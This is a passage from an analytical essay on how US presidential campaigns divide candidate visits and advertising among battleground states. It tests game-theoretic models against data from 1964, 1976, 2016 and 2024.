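| Nevada | 6 | 15 | 16 |

These seven states had 246 of the 262 events, or 94%. Advertising was a little less concentrated. Fox Business' *Harris campaign and allies spent more than $1.4B on political ads* puts their share at 79% of the $2.29 billion spent from 22 July to election day.

Fitting a concentration exponent to the table gives 1.0, which is proportional. But the standard error is about 0.33, so the figures are also consistent with the 3/2's rule. With so few states in play, a single election provides little evidence of how candidates respond to size.

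### Secrecy and reaction

Campaigns keep their plans private, but their advertising purchases and visits are easy to observe. Broadcasters must keep public files on political advertising, and in October 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported how much airtime each side had reserved in the battleground states through election day. Campaigns also announce most visits in advance, and Devine found most of the 2016 events through these announcements.

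Campaigns also choose more than once. Carter's team ranked the states in August, September and October 1976, and the August and October rankings had a correlation of only 0.12. Campaigns can now change their advertising purchases at the last minute, but reacting used to take longer. In mid-August 1964, Lyndon Johnson's advertising agency warned that even with approval the following week, it couldn't get spots on air nationwide before the third week of September.

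The balance of advertising between the two sides shifted quickly in 2024. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden in July, Donald Trump's allies began spending in North Carolina, where they had spent little before, according to Michigan Public (2024). By late August, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found Trump's side ahead in the southern and south-western battlegrounds and Harris's ahead in the three it classes as Midwestern, including Pennsylvania. In late September, the project found more pro-Harris than pro-Trump advertisements in most markets (Wesleyan Media Project, 2024). By late October the sides were level, according to its report *Trump and Harris Even in TV Ad Spots This Past Week* (2024).

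This looks like two campaigns responding to each other, but both may have been responding to the same polls, and Trump's campaign said it had always planned a surge around the party conventions. Candidates' travel shows less sign of direct responses. Devine and Kopko (2018), in *Split Tickets?*, found that the opposing ticket's earlier visits to a county did not reliably predict which running mate would go there next. They did not test whether the ticket as a whole was more likely to respond.

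### Bluffs and formulas, but no lotteries

None of the plans that Goux quotes selects states at random. The most explicit is a 1976 formula by Hamilton Jordan, Carter's campaign director. Each state got one point per electoral vote, plus points for how likely it was to vote Democratic and for how much attention it needed. Electoral votes made up half of the 1,083 points, and the campaign's effort was divided among the states in proportion to their points. Indiana had 2.5% of the points, which gave it 24 of the 947 "scheduling points" available for travel, enough for three visits by Carter and one by Joan Mondale, the running mate's wife.

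For the five states in Goux's excerpt, the formula implies a concentration exponent of about 0.8, because small states also got points for the other two factors. Bartels measured an exponent of 1.64 for the trips that Carter and Walter Mondale actually made. Their strong preference for large states evidently wasn't in the original plan, and may have developed as the campaign learned which large states were close.

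Campaigns tried to mislead each other. Ford's strategists proposed setting up "paper" organisations in safe Democratic states to make Carter defend them, and Carter's proposed an early effort in traditionally Republican states to make Ford defend those. Ford ran local television advertising for an average of 1.4 weeks in safe Democratic states and 0.4 weeks in safe Republican ones. Bluffing could explain the difference, but so could Snyder's model, in which a trailing candidate who only wants a majority should attack the leader's safe states.

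Hillary Clinton's campaign reportedly bluffed about its prospects in some states in 2016. Devine cites a journalistic account in which her staff largely kept her out of Michigan because they feared a visit would make the state look competitive. They also kept campaigning in Ohio and Iowa, partly to hide that their own analysis suggested she would lose there. Such bluffs work by changing what the rival, the press or donors believe about a state. The classic game cannot represent them because it assumes both sides already know every battlefield's value.

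The close match between the two sides' visits is further evidence against randomising. Suppose each side drew its visits independently, with every state equally likely to get anything from zero to twice its proportional share. By a rough calculation, differences in state size would then produce a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 among typical battlegrounds, and no more than 0.75 however unequal the states were. The observed correlations are 0.74 to 0.90. Campaigns might still vary the day or the town to be unpredictable, but they don't seem to vary their choice of states for this reason.

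### Winning 270, and other aims

In his memo, Jordan set a goal close to the majority objective in the models: "Our clear and single goal must be to simply win 270 electoral votes." He warned that a campaign aiming for 400 could easily fall short of 270.

Shaw's account of how campaigns plan is also evidence against the sum objective. He says they look for as many different winning combinations of states as their resources allow, and these combinations would be irrelevant under that objective. For example, a Democrat who loses Pennsylvania's 19 electoral votes could make up for them with North Carolina and Nevada, which have 22 between them. Shaw thinks Democrats lost confidence in Biden in 2024 because he had only one winning combination left, which required Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

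A campaign's objective can change when its candidate is well ahead. Carter's plan allowed for a broader campaign if he had a commanding lead by mid-October, so that he could claim a mandate. In 1964, Johnson's advisers wanted to campaign in the Midwest partly to elect more Democratic governors and members of Congress. A model with one fixed objective would misrepresent such campaigns, particularly in lopsided elections.

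In the *Battleground* data, states that leaned Democratic attracted more resources than states that leaned Republican in 2000 and 2004, and again when Barack Obama ran. Under the majority objective, both sides should favour states that lean towards whoever is ahead. The pattern fits that prediction in 2008, when Obama led, but not in 2004, when Bush led. Shaw suspects that the pattern may partly be peculiar to those elections.

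Candidates sometimes visit a state for reasons unrelated to its voters. From August 2024, Harris made two trips each to New York and California for fundraisers, according to Fox News. Public events can also be aimed at people elsewhere. Ford's 1976 plan treated the people at campaign events mainly as "backdrops for the television viewer". Event counts usually leave out private fundraisers, but they don't show whether a rally was meant for the local audience or the national news.

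### Which budgets are fixed?

The fixed-budget assumption suits some periods much better than others. From 1976 to 2000, major-party candidates accepted a spending limit in exchange for public money for the general election. As Shaw summarises the planning problem of those years, a campaign that was in Ohio could not go to Florida because it had only $72 million. This limit is very nearly the budget constraint of a Blotto game, but it no longer applied once Obama turned down public funding in 2008.

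Since then, a "side" has also become several organisations with separate budgets. WUSF (2024) lists Harris's own campaign as the biggest spender in the 2024 presidential race, with $536 million, followed by two outside groups, the Democratic FF PAC with $465 million and the Republican MAGA Inc with $383 million. Shaw points out that such a group could put $25 million into Florida. The candidate would not have to cut spending elsewhere.

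Much of the money also arrives late in the campaign. AdImpact's *Cycle in Review* (2024) reports that 51% of the $11.1 billion spent on advertising for all races in the 2024 cycle came in the last eight weeks, and attributes part of a late surge to Harris's nomination. This fits Gordon and Hartmann's model, in which total spending can grow, better than a model with a fixed budget.

Candidates' time comes closer to a fixed budget. Shaw estimates that an active nominee makes about 125 public appearances and a running mate 75 to 80, and says these numbers have been fairly steady. An earlier study, *Candidate Appearances in Presidential Elections, 1972-2000*, found some growth in the number of appearances and the areas they covered. But donations can't give a candidate more time before the election, so visits are probably a better test of a fixed-budget model than advertising.

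A campaign can't freely exchange one resource for another, and different resources don't always go to the same places. In 1964, Johnson's own visits to each state correlated at only 0.35 with visits by the people campaigning for him. In 2024, Georgia and North Carolina had 16 electoral votes each. WUSF puts advertising at $321 million in Georgia and $221 million in North Carolina, but North Carolina had 40 events and Georgia 27. Georgia therefore looks more important than North Carolina if judged by advertising, but less important if judged by events.

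Some states also require a large minimum outlay. Shaw puts the cost of a real campaign in Florida at $45 million. Under the lottery rule, the first dollar spent in a state is the most productive, but a dollar of Florida advertising may achieve almost nothing unless the campaign spends the rest of the $45 million. A campaign might therefore spend nothing in a competitive state even if it isn't randomising.

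### What a visit is worth

Devine tested whether visits by either ticket won votes in 2016, after many commentators blamed Clinton's narrow loss in Wisconsin on her never going there. He compared counties in 11 battleground states, allowing for their 2012 vote, population and balance of television advertising. Across all these states, none of the four candidates' visits had a statistically significant effect.

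Devine then looked at six states separately. A visit by Clinton to a Pennsylvania county was associated with a gain of 1.2 percentage points for the Democrats there and a loss of 1.1 for the Republicans. Mike Pence's visits to Ohio counties had similar-sized effects for the Republicans. No other candidate had a clear effect in any of the six states. Two significant results are not strong evidence, because about one would be expected by chance across the 23 combinations of candidate and state.

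If the effect of Clinton's Pennsylvania visits was real and would have carried over to Wisconsin, a visit to a county with 200,000 voters would have improved her margin by about 4,600 votes. Five such visits would have erased Trump's lead of 22,748. But Wisconsin had only ten electoral votes, and she also needed Michigan and Pennsylvania to win. Her running mate, Tim Kaine, did visit Wisconsin six times, apparently without effect.

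Earlier research on visits, reviewed by Devine, gives mixed results. Harry Truman's appearances in 1948 and Bill Clinton's in 1996 seem to have won votes, while those of their opponents, Thomas Dewey and Bob Dole, did not. One candidate's day may therefore be worth more than another's, as Jha argued. Several studies found that Dick Cheney's visits in 2000 cost the Republicans support, which Shaw attributes to Cheney bringing out at least as many Democrats as Republicans. The usual winning rules do not allow for such a loss, because in all of them extra effort in a state never reduces a side's chance of carrying it.

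### Why the higher spender often loses

In *Battleground*, Shaw puts the effects of advertising and appearances at about a point or two, much like the effects he described in his earlier work on the 2000 and 2004 elections. Althaus told Ciciora that modern campaigns, despite all their data, are not much better at moving opinion than those of the 1950s and 1960s.

Such estimates depend on the baseline researchers use. Shaw and his colleagues measured each party's gains against its average vote in the previous two or three elections. For 1952–1972, this baseline made Republican advertising look much less effective than Democratic advertising. Republicans were recovering from the Roosevelt years almost everywhere, but they gained least in the battlegrounds, where Democrats were fighting back. Republican advertising may have prevented a worse result.

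An effect of this size doesn't decide a state by itself. Given the swings Strömberg estimated, even a two-point gain in an evenly divided state raises a campaign's chance of winning it only from 50% to about 72%, whereas the highest-spender rule would raise it to 100%.

In Devine and Kopko's count for 2016, the ticket that made more visits won only six of the 11 battleground states, whereas the highest-spender rule without head starts predicts that it would win all 11. The Democrats lost Florida despite making 49 visits to the Republicans' 35, and the Republicans lost Virginia despite making 22 visits to the Democrats' five. This comparison can't measure the effect of a visit, because candidates may go more often to states where they are in trouble.

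The assumption that the side spending more in a state wins it did worse in 2024. Democrats outspent Republicans in all seven battleground states (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024), but Trump won all seven. Spending figures overstate the Democrats' advantage on television, because Harris put more than 40% of her media budget into digital advertising (Wesleyan Media Project, 2025). Still, the Democratic side paid for 60% of all presidential advertising from 22 July onward.

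A lottery rule applied separately to each state also fits badly. If the Republicans had a 40% chance in each state and the results were independent, they would win all seven about once in 600 elections. Close states tend to move together. Obama won 11 of 12 battlegrounds in 2012 with a national lead of a few points, and in September 2024 Shaw was inclined to expect one candidate to take six of the seven.

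Small effects can still decide a presidential election. In 2016, Clinton would have won if about 39,000 of Trump's voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted for her, and in 2020 similarly small shifts in a few states would have re-elected Trump. In both years, a campaign effect of one percentage point in the right states would have changed the winner.
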